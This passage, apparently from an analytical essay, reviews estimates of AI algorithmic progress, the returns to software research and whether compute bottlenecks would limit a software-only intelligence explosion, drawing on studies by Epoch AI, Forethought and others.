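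Progress may also have sped up. In the capability index, the best models' scores rose by 0.35 units a year until the spring of 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. If compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and k stayed at 0.168, the algorithmic gain rose from about 1.8-fold to 13-fold a year. An average of 3-fold a year up to 2023 and a best guess of 10-fold in 2026 could then both be right. This evidence is weak, though, because the same detection method found an acceleration 38% of the time when Ho, Denain and colleagues ran it on simulated data that had none.

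Ho bases his 10-fold estimate on all these methods and admits that he might give a different number on another day. He is more confident that efficiency grows several-fold a year, partly because a simple comparison also supports it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad knowledge test, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

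### Catching up and pushing ahead

MIRI's high figure measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls *after* some model has reached it. Progress at the frontier, meaning the gain that better algorithms give to the most capable models, is harder to measure. It depends on how well a 2019 method would have worked with today's compute, and nobody trained such a model.

Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is possible. They may also learn how the leader reached it, and they can train on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of its training compute. By the fixed-score method, that is a 33-fold gain. But someone had to train BERT first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's training compute, and distillation did not produce a model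 better than BERT.

Whether to count such gains depends on the question. The MIRI analysis includes distilled models because the method doesn't matter to people who want to know how soon a dangerous capability will become cheap. Ho, Denain and colleagues try to exclude them, although companies often don't say which models they distilled. For a loop in which the best AI systems design even better ones, the relevant measure is frontier progress, which a figure like 60-fold would badly overstate.

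Frontier progress could also be slower than catching up because a company that wants a record may accept an inefficient training run to get it sooner. A more careful team can then match the result with less compute, without inventing anything.

### Gains made after pretraining

Since late 2024, much of the improvement in AI models has come from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. For example, a lab may give the model problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. This is how companies make reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

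The 2024 language-model study excludes post-training, and the newer ones capture it only partly because companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on science and mathematics tests. In another study, individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. The AI company Anthropic published a figure of 3-fold a year, but called it informal and gave no reasoning.

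Some of these savings only shift compute from training to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without it, so whether it passes a threshold between those scores depends on the setting. One of MIRI's checks compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and performed better, which implies that training efficiency improved at least 40-fold a year. But the newer model costs more to run because it generates many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

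Running costs, which determine how many AI researchers the chips can support, have generally fallen too. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites research by Gundlach and colleagues in which the price of a given level of performance fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it fell about 3-fold a year after removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips.

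*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with the eight-month halving time for pretraining and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about 4-fold improvement a year. All three imply halving times of six to eight months. They support one another less than their closeness suggests, because the first concerns the cost of use, the second concerns pretraining and the third is an executive's guess.

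### How much of it is better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs don't look different enough.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that the missing factor is mostly data. The usual methods count any improvement that compute can't explain as algorithmic, including gains from better training text. Millidge points out that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 although the two are built almost identically. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He compares Qwen3 to a child who has prepared for one exam since birth.

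Millidge also points to laboratories' spending on examples and answers written by experts. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply them, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He admits that he has no detailed evidence. He proposes that somebody train old and new designs on both old and new data to see whether the designs or the data make the difference.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the writer Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment of this kind. The team took an open model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch. At the largest scale, 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold.

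These two savings would multiply to 44-fold if they were fully independent. Changing from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair saved only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. It's therefore risky to measure each source of progress separately and multiply the results.

The experiment was also small: by the six-operations rule, its largest runs used roughly a hundredth of the compute used to train the largest GPT-2. A small model has little capacity, so it gains more from carefully filtered text than a large one does, while several improvements to model design mainly help large training runs stay stable. The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset with scientific papers, code and legal texts, did worse than models trained on the older web pages, probably because the test consisted mostly of ordinary English questions.

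Gundlach is less convinced that the quality of the text itself explains so much. A 2024 re-creation matched the largest GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens, while the original used about 100 billion. But the original repeated its text and probably didn't use the best ratio of data to model size, so OpenAI could have avoided much of this waste without better text. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone gave a 2- to 4-fold gain over the period. He finds Millidge's view more plausible for specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

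A better dataset raises algorithmic efficiency just as a better algorithm does, but it may contribute differently to the feedback loop. If a laboratory improves its data by paying more experts every year, the gains depend on an outside input, and progress isn't sustaining itself. Better filtering is easier to automate, because an AI researcher can train small models on different selections of text and keep whichever works best, as AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted about the experiment. But most of the experiment's datasets were different selections from the same copy of the web, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed stock of text.

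## Estimating the returns to software research

Dividing these rates of efficiency growth by the growth rate of research input gives an estimate of r. The efficiency figures already vary widely, and research input is even harder to measure.

### Chess engines and four other kinds of software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the Jones equation to several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change in many games. They measured research input by the number of tests finished per day. To measure efficiency, they converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, with about 99 Elo points counting as one doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 measurements over roughly a decade.

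Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing grew 23% a year, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to the data gave an estimate of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

The two answers differ because dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives the right r only on a steady path. A team that never grows still makes progress for a while, and dividing by its zero input growth would make r infinite. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving almost three times that fast, which in the fitted model is a temporary lead over its steady path.

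The chess estimate of r, 0.83, is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data can't rule out an r above the threshold. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for that.

For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of progress. They measured research input by the number of people who published papers on the subject, then updated very vague starting assumptions about r on that one observation. The growth in authors shown below is inferred from their simple ratios.

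| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Authors grew per year | r (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of planning problem), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

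All four medians for r are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that estimate has weak support. It uses a two-year doubling time, derived from the usual doubling time for Moore's law and a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. In the SAT competitions that Grace surveyed, programs became only 5% to 15% faster a year. With the same growth in authors, those rates give an r between 0.6 and 1.7.

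The intervals also look more precise than they are. Before the update, the 90% interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37, and a single observation narrowed it to a threefold range for computer vision. Most of that narrowing comes from assuming the Jones equation, and one observation can't show whether the equation fits. Epoch AI puts more weight on Stockfish for this reason. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1.

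### How an estimate of 1.4 becomes 1.2

Eth and Davidson used evidence of this kind in March 2025, with the number of human researchers as the measure of effort. They concluded that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which puts r above 1. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden then worked through the adjustments in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organization that both Davidson papers come from.)

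Their r has a narrower meaning than the one used so far. It is the number of times software doubles when *thinking* doubles and chips stay fixed, so the threshold of 1 applies to it directly. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers.

| Step | Reasoning | r |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
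| Times 2 | Better training makes AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Times 1.45 | The vision data leave out gains made after pretraining | 4 |
| Down by a quarter | Experiment compute grew in the past but is fixed in this scenario | 3 |
| Times 9/16 | Some past gains came from being first to work at a new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Minus 0.5 | Easy improvements will run out before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

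Forethought's range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. Spreading the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale puts 58% of it above 1, which is the basis for the paper's "probably".

Several of these steps could alone decide the outcome. The doubling for smarter researchers is a compromise between estimates of 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and keeping everything else the same gives an r of 1.0. Without any adjustment for smarter researchers, r is 0.6.

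Forethought may reduce r too little to account for experiment compute. In its equation, experiment compute and thinking have equal weight. If both had grown equally fast, half of past progress would be due to compute, r would fall from 4 to 2 at that step, and the final estimate would be 0.8. Forethought makes a smaller reduction because, it argues, the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and laboratories can't run many more of those than they used to.

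The paper also estimates r counting only the gains from making AI cheaper to run, not from making it smarter. The result is 1 to 2, but this leaves out the last three cuts in the table, which would lower it to 0.3 to 0.6. So on these figures, the case for a software-only runaway depends on AI researchers getting better at research, because running more copies would not be enough.

### When efficiency and input both triple

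Cunningham and colleagues divide the two growth rates directly, for AI as a whole. They take efficiency to triple each year and research input to triple too:

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The natural logarithms turn yearly multiples into continuous growth rates.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate growth in research input by averaging the growth in staff and in compute, weighted by spending. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold. If a third of spending goes to staff, growing 2.5-fold a year, and the rest goes to compute, research input grows 3.0-fold a year. They had no data on the spending shares, but the shares hardly matter because the two growth rates are so close.

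Other plausible inputs give very different answers:

| | Input grows 2× a year | Input grows 3× a year | Input grows 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 2.5× a year | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Efficiency grows 3× a year | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Efficiency grows 10× a year | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The tenfold row is Ho's best guess for all stages of training in 2026. AI labour could produce even a sixfold rise in input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, a rate of 10,000-fold per year. If such work averaged 8% of research spending during the rise, it would push the growth of total input from threefold to nearly sixfold. Cunningham and colleagues assume the share is still small and leave it out.

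Under the rule for partial automation, progress at r = 2.1 can sustain its own acceleration only if a 1% gain in efficiency raises research input by more than 0.48%. At r = 0.6, the same gain has to raise input by more than 1.6%. Running more copies of the same AI researcher on a fixed stock of chips couldn't raise input that much, though smarter AI researchers might.

### Errors that move r across the threshold

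Headcount is the easiest input to find and one of the most misleading, because company totals include salespeople and lawyers. If total staff triple in a year when the number of researchers only doubles, the same progress that gives an r of 1 based on total staff gives 1.6 based on researchers. Counting only the few people who work on the leading chess programs, instead of everyone who writes game-playing software, would lower r for the same reason as counting only Intel.

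Erdil and colleagues note that new recruits may also be less productive than existing staff. Doubling the staff would then less than double the research effort, so r would be higher than it appears.

A second error is to credit labour with progress that came from compute. Suppose efficiency triples in a year in which researchers double and experiment compute grows 3.3-fold, and the laboratory spends equally on both. If researchers are counted as the only input, r is 1.6, and anyone who assumes that AI will replace those researchers will predict runaway progress. But the combined input grew about 2.6-fold, which gives an r of 1.16. If compute then stops growing, only AI labour still grows, and it has half the weight in the combined input. The effective r is therefore half of 1.16, or 0.58, and progress slows down.

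Most AI data series cover less than a decade, and such a short record makes it hard to learn anything beyond r itself. Erdil and colleagues had 66 yearly observations for the American economy, but research and productivity had risen together so closely that these carried about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The researchers couldn't even rule out, at the usual standard of evidence, that the measured research had no effect on productivity.

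The two growth rates may also not be comparable, because the tripling of efficiency is an average for 2012 to 2023, while the tripling of input describes staff and chips since about 2022. If input had only doubled each year from 2012 to 2023, r would be 1.6.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input also assumes a steady path, which Stockfish was not on and which AI laboratories are probably leaving. Suppose a laboratory has λ and β both at 0.5, so that r is exactly 1, and its research input and efficiency have both doubled annually for years. Then it starts to quadruple its input every year. Efficiency responds slowly, so the ratio of growth rates falls to 0.5 at first, then rises to 0.67 after one year and 0.8 after two, although the returns to research haven't changed. A slowdown makes the ratio too high, because efficiency keeps growing quickly for a while after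 input growth slows.

Cunningham and colleagues use the steady-path formula because past algorithmic progress looks smooth, and they list measurement away from that path as future work. I would treat any single value of r for AI software as a guess that could be off by at least a factor of two in either direction, which is easily enough to cross the threshold.

### How far a software-only loop would run

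If r starts above 1, the acceleration must still eventually stop. Forethought simulated how much progress might happen before then. The simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's chips never increase in number or quality.

In the simple model behind the simulation, having 30 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, speeds up research by a factor of about 15. The faster thinking contributes a factor of only 5.5, because experiments don't speed up with it, and the extra researchers working in parallel contribute a factor of 2.8. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates that imply a tenfold speed-up in software research when asked for the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when asked about each source separately. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly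 because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

The simulation draws r from between 0.4 and 3.6. It lowers r by the same amount after every doubling of software, so that r reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. Another parameter, with a median of 0.3, sets how much the pace rises when thinking doubles.

Results count in years of recent AI progress, from chips and software together:

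| Progress achieved by software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| More than 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and asks readers to trust at most one significant digit. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new generation changes the figures by one or two percentage points. If AI's help builds up gradually over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, but that version also assumes a higher r and more room for improvement.

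Forethought assumes that software has supplied about half of recent AI progress. At the old pace of research, software alone would therefore take six years to produce three years' worth of overall progress. A laboratory that becomes more than six times as fast and stays that fast would do that work within a year. About 60% of the assumed range for the initial speed-up lies above six.

With all parameters at their medians, the feedback loop adds little. An r of 1.2 makes the second doubling take 97% as long as the first, but r drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit. If that distance is 11 factors of ten, or about 37 doublings, the pace peaks roughly 12% above where it started and then declines. Almost all of the gain comes from the initial eightfold jump, as it did at Sprint Lab. The dramatic runs require both an r well above 1 and a distant limit. At r = 2.5, the pace doubles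 about every five software doublings.

### Where the limit of software might be

Forethought estimates that the limit is between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can do all the research. It makes this estimate in two stages.

The first compares AI training with human learning. By the paper's estimate, a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. If training the AI takes 10²⁸ operations, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for error in both numbers, it is between 100 and 1 million times as efficient.

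The second stage asks how far human learning is from the best possible learning:

- People die before they can learn from as much data as a brain could use. More data could bring a gain of 10 to 100,000 times.
- Only part of a person's experience is relevant to research, which is worth 3 to 10 times.
- Better teaching material might be worth 3 to 300 times.
- An artificial system avoids the brain's slow signals and other physical constraints, for a further 3 to 100 times.
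- Combining the best features of different human brains might give 3 to 10 times, better learning rules 3 to 30 times, and direct communication between copies 3 to 10 times.

Multiplying the low ends gives about four factors of ten, and multiplying the high ends gives fourteen. Forethought lowers the upper figure to ten because some of these gains may overlap. This is a real risk, since gains from better data and better model designs overlapped heavily in the experiment described on Dwarkesh Patel's website. For comparison, the largest measured gain the paper mentions is two factors of ten in three years, for GPT-2.

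Critics have objected more to the inputs than to the arithmetic. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one commenter accepted that the functions are simple but objected that the process for choosing their values is not. The paper's author agreed that the uncertainty about the limit is far wider than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He also thought that a week of reading and interviews could substantially improve the estimate, which shows how little work has gone into it so far.

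But some of the errors could mean a smaller explosion. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software explosion would go beyond a factor of ten, or about one year's worth of progress by Forethought's conversion. The steady decline of r is also an assumption. Returns could collapse long before the limit, for instance because further gains need huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run.

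### When AI can improve only one part

A growth spurt can end while software is still far from any limit. How soon it ends depends on how much of the remaining cost is in the part that AI can improve.

Suppose a training run requires 100 units. AI can improve the part that requires 99 of them, and the remaining unit is fixed. Let λ be 0.6 and β 0.4, so that r is 1.5, and let research input grow in proportion to overall efficiency.

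| AI's part has improved | Remaining cost | Overall efficiency gain | AI's part as a share of cost | Pace of overall progress, start = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 1× | 99% | 1 |
| 4× | 25.8 | 3.9× | 96% | 1.26 |
| 16× | 7.2 | 14× | 86% | 1.39 |
| 64× | 2.5 | 39× | 61% | 1.05 |
| 256× | 1.4 | 72× | 28% | 0.40 |
| 1,024× | 1.1 | 91× | 9% | 0.08 |

In this example, progress accelerates until the overall gain is around thirteenfold, then slows and almost stops, although AI's own part could keep improving forever. Someone who measured only the first three rows would see self-sustaining acceleration and might expect it to continue. Overall progress begins to slow when AI's share falls below 87.5%, but AI's own part keeps accelerating until that share falls to two-thirds, so a laboratory that tracks only the tasks its AI is good at would notice the slowdown late.

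Even so, a 39-fold gain is more than three years of progress at a tripling a year.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making an existing model run faster, and less where they are hard to check, as in designing a new kind of model. They also report that autonomous optimization often seems to reach diminishing returns quickly, though much of the evidence is informal. If AI later learns to improve a part it had not been improving, that part starts to require fewer resources too, and progress can accelerate again. Progress at a real laboratory might therefore speed up several times, with stalls in between.

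## Does software progress need more computing power?

All the estimates of r for AI software come from years in which laboratories kept adding chips. A software-only loop would have to run on a fixed number of chips, which could slow it for two reasons. First, some algorithms help only in large training runs, so their benefit stops growing when training compute does. Second, researchers need compute for experiments to find out which ideas work. Either problem can occur without the other. One idea might help training runs of any size but take a thousand trial runs to find, while another might be obvious without experiments but give no benefit until somebody trains a huge model with it.

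### Taking a modern model apart

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They began with ablations, in which they put one older part back into a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The model was a Transformer with 3.6 million weights. Google researchers introduced the Transformer design in 2017, and nearly all language models still use it.

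| Newer part | Older part | Compute saved by the newer part |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's work | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | under 1.05-fold |

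These gains also overlap. Four changes made since 2017 would have cut the computing power needed for training 3.55-fold if their separate effects multiplied. Together they cut it only 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold if one compares individual training runs instead of fitted trends. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates the modern engine's contribution.

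They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can use every earlier token directly. At this small scale, the total gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer was 7.9-fold. Published estimates suggest that changes they couldn't easily test might add another factor of about ten: twofold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together that makes about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

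### An advantage that grows with the training run

The missing progress could be real if some inventions help large training runs more than small ones. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted a curve to the rest:

excess loss = constant × C^(−α)

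C is training compute, and α measures how quickly loss falls as compute increases. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

This small difference matters more as compute grows. Ten times the compute cuts the Transformer's excess loss by 19%, because 10^(−0.093) is 0.81. The LSTM needs 24 times the compute for the same cut, because 10^(0.093/0.067) is 24. So the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold every time its training compute grows tenfold. The advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77-fold. The modern Transformer and a version with 2017-style parts had almost the same α, so the improvements since then seem to help about equally at every size.

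One other gain that depended on scale came from a better recipe for training the same design. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the older recipe gives a model with 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens. The newer one gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. By the study's formula, switching to the newer recipe cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. These savings apply only to laboratories that had followed the older recipe, and nobody outside the laboratories knows which ones did.

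The study accounts for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 training compute. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better recipe 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The first two changes depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, counted in doublings. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would give.

The exact total is uncertain. By the six-operations rule, the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating to 65,000 times as many operations. If the gap between the two values of α is off by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, and better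 settings might narrow the gap between them.

The evidence that much of the progress depends on scale is stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues call it conclusive. The scale-dependent share might even be higher than 88%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which the MIT study treats as a constant twofold, also seems to grow with compute. It cites one paper's estimate of 7-fold at 10²² operations and another's of 20-fold at 10²⁰. The two papers disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it keeps rising with scale.

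### Chips that get counted as ideas

If an old invention becomes more valuable as training runs grow, some of the progress credited to algorithms is due to greater computing power. Consider a laboratory that discovers nothing new and trains the same design on more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

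This affects r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. At 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency doubled only 37% as many times as at 2023 training compute (log 20 divided by log 3,360). The researchers were the same in both cases, so r is also 37% as large. An estimate of 1.2 would drop to 0.44.

That correction is too severe for a software-only loop, which would freeze training compute at today's level rather than at 10¹⁶ operations. The laboratory would keep the large advantage that Transformers already have at today's level and lose only its yearly growth. Forethought makes a milder comparison, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled every 13 months with training compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the progress at that slower rate comes from the invention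 of the Transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in an appendix. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A · T. In the extreme model it is

capability = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. With invented numbers, and T frozen at 100 until the last row:

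| Algorithmic efficiency, A | Training compute, T | Usual model | Extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

Once A reaches 100, more AI research can't raise capability above T². The elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency drops from 1 to 0, which breaks the feedback loop. In the last row, the laboratory doubles its chips and capability quadruples, because the extra compute also lets it use better algorithms that already existed.

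The model also shows how an analyst could badly overestimate algorithmic progress. Suppose A is far above T and training compute grows fourfold a year. Capability then grows 16-fold a year. An analyst who assumes the usual model would credit half of those doublings to algorithms and conclude that efficiency grows fourfold a year, even though nobody has discovered anything. They would also expect that progress to continue if the stock of chips were frozen, when in fact it would stop completely.

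### Did researchers look for algorithms that need scale?

Cunningham and colleagues also give the best objection to their own model. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their compute was growing. They had little reason to search for methods they would soon outgrow or that needed more compute than they could hope to get. If compute stopped growing, or if someone told an AI system to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, research might shift to getting more out of each run. University laboratories with small budgets already do some of this.

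There is some evidence that certain methods help only when compute is limited. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps at low compute but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. A laboratory expecting ten times the compute next year would drop filtering, but it might keep it if it were stuck with its present chips. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, who work at a small fixed size, also keep finding improvements that may not carry over to larger models.

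Progress in small training runs has hardly looked like a runaway so far. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, efficiency at 10¹⁶ operations grew only about 1.3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with 2.1-fold a year when training compute grew at the rate seen in notable models. Redirecting research would probably recover some of the lost progress, but nobody has shown that it would recover most.

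Dependence on scale could also make a later explosion *more* likely. Forethought imagines that each level of compute unlocks its own pool of algorithms. In that case, we can learn little about the next pool from earlier ones, and a loop that starts when training runs use 10³² operations might yield far more algorithms than one that starts at 10²⁷. This possibility is a reason to be less sure of any forecast based on past data, including pessimistic ones.

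All this evidence concerns pretraining. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and nobody has measured how its benefit changes with compute. The benefit probably depends partly on scale, because a model must sometimes solve a problem before training can reinforce its successes.

### Why laboratories run so many experiments

Ideas that need scale are also hard to recognize in small tests, where a better design may look only slightly better, or even worse. The 2020 recipe went wrong partly because the OpenAI researchers drew their conclusions from models that were too small. Large tests make better designs easier to identify. In Forethought's example, if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would now beat a well-tuned LSTM by a huge margin.

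Experiments take up most of the compute that laboratories use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to training that didn't directly produce a released model, and the rest went to final training runs. They also cite 2026 estimates with similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models. These figures cover only compute, while total research spending also includes salaries.

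Laboratories that use a large share of their compute for experiments evidently find them valuable. But that share doesn't measure how easily labour can replace experiment compute. We would need to know this to predict how well a laboratory could manage without more experiments if it suddenly had a million extra researchers to plan each one.

### The speed limit for unlimited researchers

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research. With equal weights, it is

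pace = (½ · E^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is experiment compute and L is the labour of human or AI researchers. Both are 1 today, so the pace is also 1. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at ρ = 0 the pace is the square root of the product of E and L. Below zero they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

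If E stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows without limit. Only the experiment term then remains, so the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, the laboratory can't go faster than 2⁵, or 32, times its present pace, no matter how many AI researchers it runs.

| Labour, compared with today | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
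| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no limit |

Epoch AI had argued that a bottleneck of this kind would soon stop a software explosion. It cited a 2014 estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which implies a limit of 5.7. Davidson reports that estimates across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, with limits between about 2 and 100.

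A speed limit doesn't by itself rule out self-sustaining acceleration before progress reaches that limit, but it makes such acceleration much harder. Suppose a laboratory already has 1,000 times today's labour. At ρ = 0, another 1% of labour raises its research input by 0.5%, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to keep accelerating. At ρ = −0.2, the same 1% adds only 0.2%, so r has to exceed 5. At ρ = −0.4, r has to exceed about 17. A larger initial jump in labour weakens the feedback loop that follows, because each additional researcher has fewer experiments to work with.

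*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that, in the long run, a loop with complementary inputs and fixed experiment compute explodes only if ideas get *easier* to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

AI researchers also run on chips, so they compete with experiments for them. Suppose a laboratory splits its chips equally between the two, and its AI researchers then come to need only a thousandth of the computing power to do the same work. The laboratory should keep the equal split if ρ = 0, but give the researchers only 12% of the chips if ρ = −0.4. It would therefore be a sign of a bottleneck if laboratories gave AI researchers a smaller share of their chips as the researchers became more efficient. OpenAI has reported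 a steep rise in the share of research compute that goes to AI coding, but this may only mean that the AI has recently become good enough to be worth using.

### Two opposite answers from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can replace researchers in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the laboratories responded when compute became cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a laboratory can replace people with chips, the more chips per employee it will buy when this happens. A laboratory that needs a fixed number of chips for every researcher will hardly change the mix.

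The reported result is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises tenfold at σ = 1 and stays the same at σ = 0.

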